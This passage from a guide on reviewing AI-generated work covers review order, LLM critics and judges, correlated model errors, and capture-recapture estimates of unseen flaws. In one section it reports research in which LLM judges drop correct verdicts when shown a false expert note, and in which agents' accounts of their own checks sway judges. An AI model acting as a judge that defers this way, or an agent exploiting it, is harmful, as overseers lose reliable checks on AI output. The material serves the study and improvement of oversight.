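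People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. By the paper's counts, the model was wrong once per person, or 192 times, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of those cases (38%). Their overall accuracy implies that they also got wrong about 100 (18%) of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly. In review terms, they had 38% recall on the model's errors and an 18% false alarm rate. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they lost more correct answers to false alarms than they gained by catching errors.

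Even the 38% overstates how often people caught the model's errors through their own questioning or reasoning. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot itself argued for the right answer during the conversation, and another 12 were due to things like lucky guesses and slips. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, in which people drew out a contradiction or worked out the right answer from what the chatbot told them.

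Before the conversation, half of the participants also read arguments for both answers, written by the model. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant difference. But they moved less towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so someone should repeat it before teams rely on it.

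### Checking the answer online

The second study gave people more time and better tools, with 106 freelancers each working through 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each one, they stated their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look into when checking its answer.

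The list didn't help. People who had it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions would lead a non-expert to something useful, so better guidance might still help.

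More worryingly, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's explanation. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so someone who checks them one by one may become surer of a false conclusion. It's probably better to start by checking the claim that would overturn the answer if it were false.

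Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may therefore raise weak reviewers' scores and lower those of strong reviewers. The evidence for this is weak, because the group was tiny and the researchers recruited it separately.

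In both studies, people made a first guess before seeing the model's output, and many still deferred to it. These results don't show that reviewing first is useless, because a guess about an unfamiliar subject is easier to abandon than the specific findings of a programmer who has spent an hour on a review.

### What is left of an optimistic result

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In their experiment, people who could question a chatbot did better than people working alone and better than the model alone. One task used exam questions from many subjects, and the other gave people up to five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story.

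| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Only five people worked on each task, and the researchers left out one from each because that person did so well alone (84% and 89%) that the model could add little. On the exam questions, access to the model also raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, which moved them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

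Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly, both in the original data and in a replication. This suggests that the results may have been good because people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole gain, even if people never cross-examined the model. Each exam question had four choices, so someone who scores 57% by guessing whenever they are unsure must know about 43% of the answers. The model scored 57% when asked directly. If it does equally well on the 57% of questions the person doesn't know, the two together score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what people with the model scored.

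This doesn't prove that people used the strategy. They may have had longer conversations about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The reanalysis also found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the story questions, so the explanation may not apply there. The experiment is still good evidence that people and a model can do better together when each has knowledge the other lacks. But people will have less to add as models learn more, and the experiment is weak evidence that people can catch the errors of a model that has more knowledge than they do.

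### Evidence from other tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments that they cite illustrates the difference:

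| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer who knows the subject well can make good use of an AI verdict, while one who doesn't may only make the verdict worse.

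These experiments ended in June 2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found much the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual figures may be wrong. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is a reason to give reviewers a separate job, such as checking whether an analysis answers the right question, instead of asking them to approve the AI's verdict.

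About 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis came from choices between fixed options, which is closer to accepting or rejecting an output than to listing its flaws. A person who adds to an AI critique can't lower its recall unless they delete a real flaw, so a combined list of flaws could do better than a combined verdict.

### Code reviewers who start from an AI critique

Tufano and colleagues tested this with 29 developers, nearly all of them professionals, who did 72 reviews of 12 small programs. The researchers had inserted 48 issues, from duplicated code to serious bugs, into the programs. Developers began a third of the reviews from scratch and a third from a critique by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the remaining third, the researchers gave them a critique that named every inserted issue and presented it as AI-written. Reviewers could keep, edit or delete the comments they were given and add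 their own.

| Starting point | Inserted issues already listed (mean) | Inserted issues in the final review (median) | All issues in the final review (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50% | 7.7 |
| ChatGPT's critique | 42% | 50% | 11.8 |
| Complete critique | 100% | 100% | 9.6 |

ChatGPT's critique made the reviews longer but did not help reviewers find a larger share of the inserted issues. Two outside developers judged the other issues ChatGPT raised to be less severe on average than the inserted ones. Reviewers kept about seven of its nine comments and mostly stayed near the lines it had flagged. Together, the reviews that started from scratch commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those that started from ChatGPT's critique.

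Reviewers might have found many more issues by working separately from ChatGPT and then merging the two lists. If a person finds 50% of the issues, ChatGPT finds 42% and their misses are independent, the merged list covers 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). They probably share some blind spots, which would lower this figure. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from starting with ChatGPT's critique, since the true recall of reviewers who did so could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds within the margin of error.

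Neither critique saved a significant amount of time, because reviewers had to check each comment against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem in a randomised trial in which some reviewers saw AI-written patches based on their own comments. Their reviews took longer, and engineers explained that they felt obliged to check the patches too. Hiding the patches unless reviewers clicked to see them removed the delay.

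*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a study at the Swedish company WirelessCar, found that developers generally preferred seeing an AI review first to asking an AI for help during the review. Their preference depended partly on how well they knew the code, and it doesn't show which arrangement finds more flaws.

Reviewers who start from a critique do much better if the critique is good. Those who received the complete list usually reported every inserted issue, and Saunders and colleagues' critiques also helped people find more flaws. But people who edited CriticGPT's critiques didn't make them more comprehensive. Once a critic is better than its reviewer, the two together seem to find about as many flaws as the critic would alone.

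### Evidence without a verdict

A reviewer can also see what an AI critic found without seeing its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. One group worked unaided, and nine other groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main comparison covered 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about. It judged 60% of these correctly, while unaided people averaged 69%.

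The only help that significantly improved people's accuracy was a list of search results and quotations from web pages, with no reasoning or verdict. It raised their accuracy to 73%.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

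Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. These arguments didn't help people when the AI was right or mislead them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored the arguments.

The benefit of showing only evidence is modest and may not last. Its p-value was 0.023, but with nine kinds of help tested, one could easily look useful by chance. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, showing them only quotations as evidence no longer made a significant difference. In that round, showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. A team should retest its setup as its reviewers improve.

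### Model judges that defer

Model reviewers can also be swayed by someone else's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four LLM judges that could inspect an agent's work with tools, for example by running code or querying a database. When the researchers added a false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict, the judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had otherwise got right, depending on the judge and the task.

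In 67–75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. They also reversed themselves more often in longer investigations, so telling a judge to check more thoroughly may not help. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success.

An agent's description of its own work can also make a judge reject more good answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations with or without an account, but the share of good ones they rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one.

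This varied widely between models. Two Claude models changed relatively little, while one open-weight model went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting nearly all of them. The false alarms arose partly because the customer reviews in the prompt didn't say which restaurant they described. Labelling the reviews reduced false alarms in all five models, but three still rejected more good recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. The prompt always contained the evidence against a bad recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether a detailed account would hide a subtler error.

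A judge's first prompt should therefore leave out earlier verdicts. It's also worth testing whether the judge does better without the agent's account of its own checks, though the judge still needs the sources and test results. If an earlier finding matters, the team can show it to the judge after the judge records a verdict, and have a person review any reversal.

### Choosing the order of work

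The table compares the main options. The figures come from different tasks, so they don't rank the options against each other.

| What happens | Effect on recall | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI critique, then human review | No gain from ChatGPT's critique (50% either way); 100% with a complete one | Not measured for code reviewers; people removed some of CriticGPT's invented problems |
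| Quick guess, then a conversation with the model | People caught 38% of the model's wrong answers | They got about 18% of its right answers wrong |
| Arguments for both sides | More of the model's errors caught in one study, no significant effect in another | No clear increase |
| Evidence without a verdict | Overall accuracy rose by 4 points at first, with no significant gain later | Not reported separately |
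| Full human review, then AI critique | Up to 71% in the code experiment if misses were independent, but untested | The critic's false alarms come on top of the reviewer's, but untested |

For a capable reviewer with enough time, the most sensible default is to do a full review before reading the AI critique, so that the reviewer's findings are recorded before the critique can influence them. Tufano and colleagues suggest this order but didn't test it. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. The risk of influence may be smaller with human comments, since Spadini and colleagues found that these reminded reviewers of a neglected kind of bug without significantly distracting them from others.

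An AI critique should add points that human reviewers missed, but someone has to sort through them. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests and raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made. About 40% of its additional points were meaningful, so a reviewer would have had to dismiss the rest.

Showing the critique first makes sense when the reviewer has little time or knows much less than the critic. Before doing this, the team should confirm on its own test set that the critic has much higher recall than the reviewer. It can then ask the reviewer to verify each finding and read at least one important part of the output that the critique doesn't mention. Showing arguments for both sides works well for a single yes-or-no question, especially if the reviewer already knows the model's answer.

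A team can compare two orders by randomly assigning reviewers to them and using the same outputs in both groups, including some without flaws as controls. To detect a difference between 50% and 71% recall four times out of five, each group needs about 85 chances to find a flaw, such as ten reviewers who each read outputs with eight or nine flaws in total. It needs more if some reviewers are much better than others or some flaws are much harder to find. The review tool should save each reviewer's comments just before the critique appears, so that the team can see which real flaws the reviewer added or deleted after seeing it.

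## Combining reviewers and estimating the flaws that none found

When two reviewers work separately and merge their lists, the second adds only the flaws that the first missed. If their recalls are $r_1$ and $r_2$ and their misses are independent, both overlook a given flaw with probability $(1-r_1)(1-r_2)$, so

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)$$

Two reviewers who each find 60% of the flaws would together find 84% if their misses were independent. Real pairs often find fewer, because reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

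### Six models on the same planted errors

Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in scientific papers, and their test shows how large the shortfall can be. Using the same review program, GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 68.1%. If their misses were independent, the two together would find 91% (1 − 0.284 × 0.319). Adding the four cheaper models, which found 33–56% each, should have raised coverage to 99%.

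All six models together found 83.3% of the errors (95% interval 79.7–86.9%), so the best two combined can't have found more than that. GPT-5.5 missed 28.4% of the errors, and the other five models combined found only about 41% of the errors it missed, even though Claude alone found 68% of all the errors.

The answer key may explain part of this, since a good critic might rightly ignore planted errors that were invalid or debatable. But independence can also fail because some flaws are harder for everyone. Suppose an output has 50 easy flaws, which any reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which any reviewer finds 30% of the time. Each reviewer finds 60 flaws on average. Although neither influences the other, two reviewers together find about 75, rather than the 84 they would find if every flaw had the same 60% chance of being found.

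Pairs of human reviewers sometimes come closer to statistical independence. In the 308 industrial inspections, individuals found an average of 53% of the known faults and teams of two found about 76%, close to the 78% that the formula predicts for independent reviewers.

### One, two or four human reviewers

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) used 88 inspections at Lucent Technologies to test whether larger teams find more defects. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each piece of code, which was typically about 300 lines. Reviewers read the code alone and then met to agree on a list of defects. A second team of the same size also inspected some of the code, in some cases only after the author had repaired what the first team found.

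Single reviewers found fewer defects per line than teams of two or four, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Splitting four people into two separate pairs, or having two people inspect separately, did no better than keeping them in one team. The finding about single reviewers is tentative, because it rests on only seven inspections and the differences among the arrangements weren't significant overall.

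The extra reviewers required more hours of work. With two-person teams, repairs between sessions also caused delays. The median wait from the request to the last meeting was 20 working days, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements. The researchers dropped this arrangement after four inspections, having seen no clear gain in defects found.

Teams of four found no more defects than pairs did, and overlap between reviewers doesn't explain why. In the median inspection, reviewers' individual lists had no defects in common, and people in teams of four each found about as many defects as people in pairs. The larger teams should therefore have brought more defects to their meetings. But those meetings rejected a larger share of the issues people raised, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the rejected issues were real defects. A typical inspection found only three or four defects,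 so chance may also have hidden a modest gain from larger teams.

The experiment measured defects per line, so it can't show what share of the defects two reviewers find. Still, its results are a good reason to try two reviewers before using four, and to have someone check each alleged flaw instead of letting reviewers dismiss it in a meeting.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, when random picks would agree a third of the time. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. (Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would probably agree more often than random picks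 do.)

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 to 7 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy and other features. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy mattered more. The researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

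This measure shows whether two models make the same mistake when both fail, which matters most when one reviews the other's work. A critic that shares the author's misconception will probably accept the output. For two critics of the same output, it matters more how often they fail together. One measure of this, called error consistency, is

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

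where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time match on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91%, then $k$ is 0.5, halfway between independence and failing on exactly the same questions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* extends this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models give each answer. The researchers compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that stronger models were more similar to each other. Because the developers differed, companies reusing their own work can't fully explain this. When nine models judged answers by others, all nine gave higher marks to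 models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

Changing the model still helps a little. Hossain and colleagues found that two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39 when the judges differed only in their training seed (the number that sets the random choices made in training), and 0.24 on average when the judges were different models. But neither a new model family nor a new style of prompt eliminated the shared errors.

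### Pooling findings instead of voting

A team with several AI critics can pool their findings or take a vote. Voting works badly when critics share errors. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. On three sets of 1,000 items, the majority vote scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single model scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%.

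All nine models were wrong on 51 items in the first set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. Still, adding similar judges would hardly help, because at the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

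*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but that figure is partly luck, since one of 15 models will often pick the right option by chance. A team that sees only the 15 answers also can't tell which model to believe.

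A list of flaws is different because people can check each finding. If only one of five critics reports that a function crashes on an empty list, someone can run it and see. Suppose five critics each find 30% of the flaws and their misses are independent. Their pooled lists would include 83% of the flaws, but at least three critics would report only 16%. A majority rule discards most of what the extra critics add, so it makes sense only when false alarms are very harmful and nobody can check the findings.

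### Claude and Codex reviewing each other's code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model should review its own code or another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems, and each then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

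| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Correct programs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 83 → 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 83 → 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 → 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 106 → 96 |

Using a different model as reviewer did harm when Codex reviewed Claude's drafts. Codex fixed as many of the wrong drafts as Claude did, but it broke 10 more programs than it fixed. A different reviewer may have helped when Claude reviewed Codex's drafts. Claude fixed five more of them than Codex did, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

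The fixes don't show that Claude found the flaws in Codex's drafts. Claude alone solved 106 of the problems, so it could have scored about as well by ignoring each draft and writing its own program. One of the fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program. Using Claude as the writer was also cheaper, at 23 cents per problem compared with 44 cents for a Codex draft and a Claude review.

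The damage probably came partly from requiring the reviewer to return a program. In one case, Codex replaced a working method for finding medians with a new one that failed the tests. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to intervene. A stricter rule would let the reviewer only report flaws, and the program would be changed only if a test confirmed one. This would prevent the reviewer from breaking the program directly. Xiang and colleagues tried neither approach.

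### Estimating unseen flaws from the overlap

The overlap between two reviewers' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then later see what share of a second catch is marked. According to Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025), the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same calculation for two proofreaders in 1975.

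Suppose reviewer A finds 24 flaws and reviewer B finds 20, with 12 on both lists. Together they have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different flaws. B found 12 of A's 24, which suggests that B finds about half of all flaws. If B's 20 flaws are half of the total, there are 40. In general, if the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws and share $m$, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{24\times 20}{12}=40$$

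so about 8 flaws remain unseen. The calculation also gives A a recall of 60% (12 of B's 20). Putting 60% and 50% into the independence formula gives 80% coverage, which matches 32 out of 40, because both calculations rest on the same assumption.

Chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A common approximation gives a 95% interval of about 30 to 48 flaws in total. Since the reviewers have already found 32, the number unseen could be anywhere from none to about 16, even if all of these assumptions hold:

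- Both reviewers examine the same version of the output, and neither sees the other's findings.
- Each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the flaws, though one reviewer can be better than the other.
- Every flaw on the lists is real.
- Someone has correctly matched the flaws that appear on both lists.

The table shows what happens to the example when some of these assumptions fail.

| What differs from the example | Estimated total | True total |
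|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| There are 20 more flaws that neither reviewer can see | 40 | 60 |
| Each list also has four false alarms of its own | 56 | 40 |
| Two of the shared flaws look like different ones | 48 | 40 |

The 20 invisible flaws are the most dangerous because they appear on neither list and so can't affect any number in the formula. The estimate stays at 40, and the team believes 8 flaws remain when there are really 28. Flaws like this could easily come from a library that neither reviewer knows or a requirement that nobody gave them.

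Flaws that are hard but not impossible to find can also make the estimate too low. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, each reviewer finds 60 and they share about 45, so the estimated total is 80. Together they have found 75, so the estimate implies that 5 remain, when 25 actually do.

Nguyen and colleagues' results can be used to test capture-recapture on language models. For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5.5 found 71.6 and Claude found 68.1. Since all six models together found only 83.3, these two must have found at least 56.4 of the same errors. Capture-recapture would therefore have estimated at most 86.5 errors in total, with about 3 missed by both models. They actually missed at least 16.7, though some of those may not have been real errors.

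Two runs of the same model would usually be even more misleading. If each run reports 24 flaws and 22 appear in both, the runs have found 26 distinct flaws and the estimated total is 26.2. The high overlap shows that the model is consistent, but it could be just as high if both runs missed the same half of the flaws.

The estimate can also be far too high when reviewers look for different things. If a team asks A to look for security problems and B to check calculations, the two reviewers will share few findings however thorough they are. If they share none, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture at Lucent and gave it up, partly because inspectors often found completely different defects.

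### Accuracy in software inspections

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested the method on requirements documents with known defects. Software professionals at NASA had each searched these documents alone in earlier experiments. The researchers combined the individual lists to simulate every possible team of a given size, then compared the estimate for each team with the number of known defects.

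The estimates were usually too low. With two or three reviewers, none of the tested versions was accurate enough to rely on, and even the best version with three was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five reviewers, the best versions were typically off by between 5% and 16%, though some individual estimates were much further off. For some documents, the known defects included only those that people found later in development, so the real underestimates may have been larger.

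For four or more reviewers, Briand and colleagues recommend a method called the jackknife, which allows some flaws to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat N = D+\frac{k-1}{k}f_1$$

where $k$ is the number of reviewers, $D$ is the number of different flaws they found, and $f_1$ is the number that exactly one reviewer found. If four reviewers find 32 flaws and 12 of these appear on only one list, the estimate is 32 + ¾ × 12 = 41. The idea is that many flaws with a single finder suggest many with none. But $f_1$ can't be larger than $D$, so this form can never indicate that more than half of the flaws are unseen. It would fail badly for a group of critics who find only a tenth of them.

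Later research has mostly supported this choice. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations recommend the jackknife, but that people lacked experience using it in practice.

Attempts to correct the underestimates have had mixed results. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, got better estimates by grouping faults by how many reviewers had found them and adjusting for past experience. However, their reviewers looked for spelling and grammar mistakes, which are probably more alike than software defects. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried correcting new estimates by the size of the errors in past ones. The researchers identified theoretical limits to this approach,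 and their data confirmed those limits.

The method is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two reviewers looked for the same kinds of flaw and their confirmed findings barely overlap, the output probably contains many more flaws and needs another review. If their findings overlap almost completely, the reviewers may have found everything or may share a blind spot, and the formula gives the same estimate in both cases.

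### Choosing the second reviewer

The best second reviewer is the one who finds the most of what the first one misses, which isn't always the one with the highest recall. If $r_{2|1}$ is the second reviewer's recall on the first one's misses, then

$$\text{coverage}=r_1+(1-r_1)\,r_{2|1}$$

This formula doesn't assume independence. In the invented example below, the first critic finds 60 of 100 flaws, and the weaker candidate is the better second critic.

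| Candidate | Flaws found | Already found by the first critic | New flaws | Coverage of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model similar to the first critic | 65 | 52 | 13 | 73% |
| Person who knows the project | 40 | 18 | 22 | 82% |

Comparing candidates for a second reviewer on the flaws that the first critic missed takes a fairly large test set. If the first critic finds 60% of flaws, a team needs about 100 known flaws to have 40 missed ones for the comparison. One candidate should be a second run of the first critic, since it takes no extra setup and any other reviewer should have to beat it. The team should also count each candidate's false alarms, because someone has to check all of them.

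If the first reviewer is a language model, the most promising second reviewer to test is a person who knows the project. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with official reviews, people and AI systems both commented on only 23% of the paragraphs that either flagged. In the test with planted errors, GPT-5.5, Claude and the group of four cheaper models all commented on 32% of the paragraphs that any of them flagged, even though three reviewers are less likely to overlap than two. These percentages are shares of paragraphs, not of real flaws, so they only suggest which kind of second reviewer to test first.

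When no suitable person has time and a second model reviews instead, the second-best model isn't necessarily the best partner for the best one. Claude had the second-highest recall in that test, but on average it flagged only 0.7 paragraphs per paper that no other model did. The four cheaper models together added 4.2, though four models had more chances to add something, and some of their comments were presumably false alarms. If a model wrote the output, the critic should preferably be at least as capable as that model and, as Dong's results suggest, come from another developer.

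If the first reviewer is a person, an LLM critic is usually the cheaper addition, but a second person makes more sense when spotting the likely flaws takes knowledge that isn't written down. Adding either achieves little if every reviewer's recall is very low. Even with no overlap, the three AI agents that reviewed instruction files would together have covered less than 9% of people's concerns. A team in that position should first find out why its reviewers miss so much.

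## Estimating what a whole review process lets through

A team that knows roughly what its reviewers miss can estimate how many flaws will remain in the outputs it accepts. The arithmetic is easy, but some of the inputs will usually be guesses, so the team should give the estimate as a range and check it against an audit.

### A worked estimate for 1,000 code changes

Suppose coding agents submit 1,000 changes that pass their tests. An LLM critic reviews each change, then a person reviews it and reads the critique only after finishing. The team fixes every flaw that either of them finds. The estimate covers four kinds of serious flaw and excludes style.

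An input is "measured" if it comes from the team's own changes and reviewers, "borrowed" if it comes from someone else's study, and "guessed" otherwise. This invented team has measured one input, the share of logic errors its critic finds, which was 20 of 40 in a test set. The brackets give the range for each input. Most of the ranges for borrowed inputs are also partly guesses.

| Kind of flaw | Number in 1,000 changes | Critic's recall | Person's recall |
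|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 60 (20–170), borrowed | 50% (35–65%), measured | 35% (20–60%), borrowed |
| Familiar security weakness | 30 (15–45), borrowed | 70% (50–80%), borrowed | 65% (40–80%), borrowed |
| Missing input check | 20 (10–40), guessed | 30% (15–60%), guessed | 20% (10–30%), borrowed |
| Performance problem | 10 (5–20), guessed | 0% (0–15%), borrowed | 30% (10–50%), guessed |

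The number of logic errors comes from Shen and colleagues' Django patches, where stricter tests would reject about 167 in 1,000. The request clearly required the tested behaviour in about 18 of those 167, or about 61 counting the unclear cases. The table rounds these figures.

Even 170 may be too low for some models. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 300 test-passing patches that models wrote during training. It found 87 (29%) wrong and couldn't settle another 116. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject about half of agents' test-passing changes, after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some of those rejections concerned only code quality, so the rate of serious flaws is lower.

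*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found "security smells", code patterns that often indicate a weakness, in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The share with an actual weakness could be lower, because some smells are harmless, or higher, because not every weakness produces a smell.

These frequencies have to be measured in changes that haven't been reviewed yet. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) concludes that agents' merged pull requests carry no more defect risk than people's. But merged changes have already passed whatever checks the project uses, so their defect risk would understate that of the changes reviewers see.

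The borrowed figures for the critic come from *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), which tested five models on 150 code samples. All five found about 70% of the security flaws, and four found none of the performance problems. Only 16 samples concerned performance, so those four models' true recall on performance problems could still be well above zero. The borrowed figures for the person come from the experiments on working memory and on unchecked vacation requests.

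The last input is the overlap between the two reviewers. If $M$ is the higher of their two recalls, $m$ is the lower and their misses are independent, the weaker reviewer adds $m(1-M)$ to coverage. Let $w$ be the share of that addition that disappears because both miss the same flaws. Then, out of $N$ flaws,

$$\text{residual flaws} = N(1-M)\bigl(1-(1-w)\,m\bigr)$$

With $w = 0$ the two reviewers' misses are independent, and with $w = 1$ the weaker reviewer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. $w$ was below 0.1 for the pairs of engineers in the 308 industrial inspections and at least 0.4 for the two best models on Nguyen and colleagues' planted errors. For a person paired with an LLM critic, 0.25 is a guess, with a range of 0 to 0.5.

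For logic errors, the middle case is 60 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), or about 22. The low case sets every input to its most favorable value, and the high case does the opposite. (The totals can differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

| Kind of flaw | Left, low case | Left, middle case | Left, high case | Coverage, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 3 | 22 | 99 | 63% |
| Familiar security weakness | 1 | 5 | 18 | 85% |
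| Missing input check | 3 | 12 | 32 | 41% |
| Performance problem | 2 | 7 | 18 | 30% |
| All four | 8 | 46 | 168 | 62% |

A range of 8 to 168 is uncomfortably wide, though the inputs are unlikely to all be at their best or all at their worst at once. Changing one input at a time shows which is most worth measuring. Varying the number of logic errors moves the middle total between 31 and 86. Varying the critic's recall on logic errors moves it only between 39 and 52, and varying the overlap moves it only between 41 and 50. So this team should find out how often its agents make logic errors before it runs more tests on its critic.

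The estimate also assumes that people fix the flaws they find. If they left 7% of those flaws unfixed, as in the security reviews of OpenSSL and PHP, about 5 more would remain.

### What an average recall hides

Using average recall for all kinds of flaw barely changes the estimated total but can distort the estimate for each kind. Across all 120 flaws, the critic's recall is 48% and the person's is 40%. With these averages, the same formula gives 44 residual flaws, close to the 46 calculated by kind. But applying the averages to each kind gives 11 remaining security weaknesses and 7 missing input checks, while the calculation by kind gives 5 and 12. A team relying on the averages might hire a security specialist and leave the more numerous missing checks unfixed, so employees could still buy negative vacation days.

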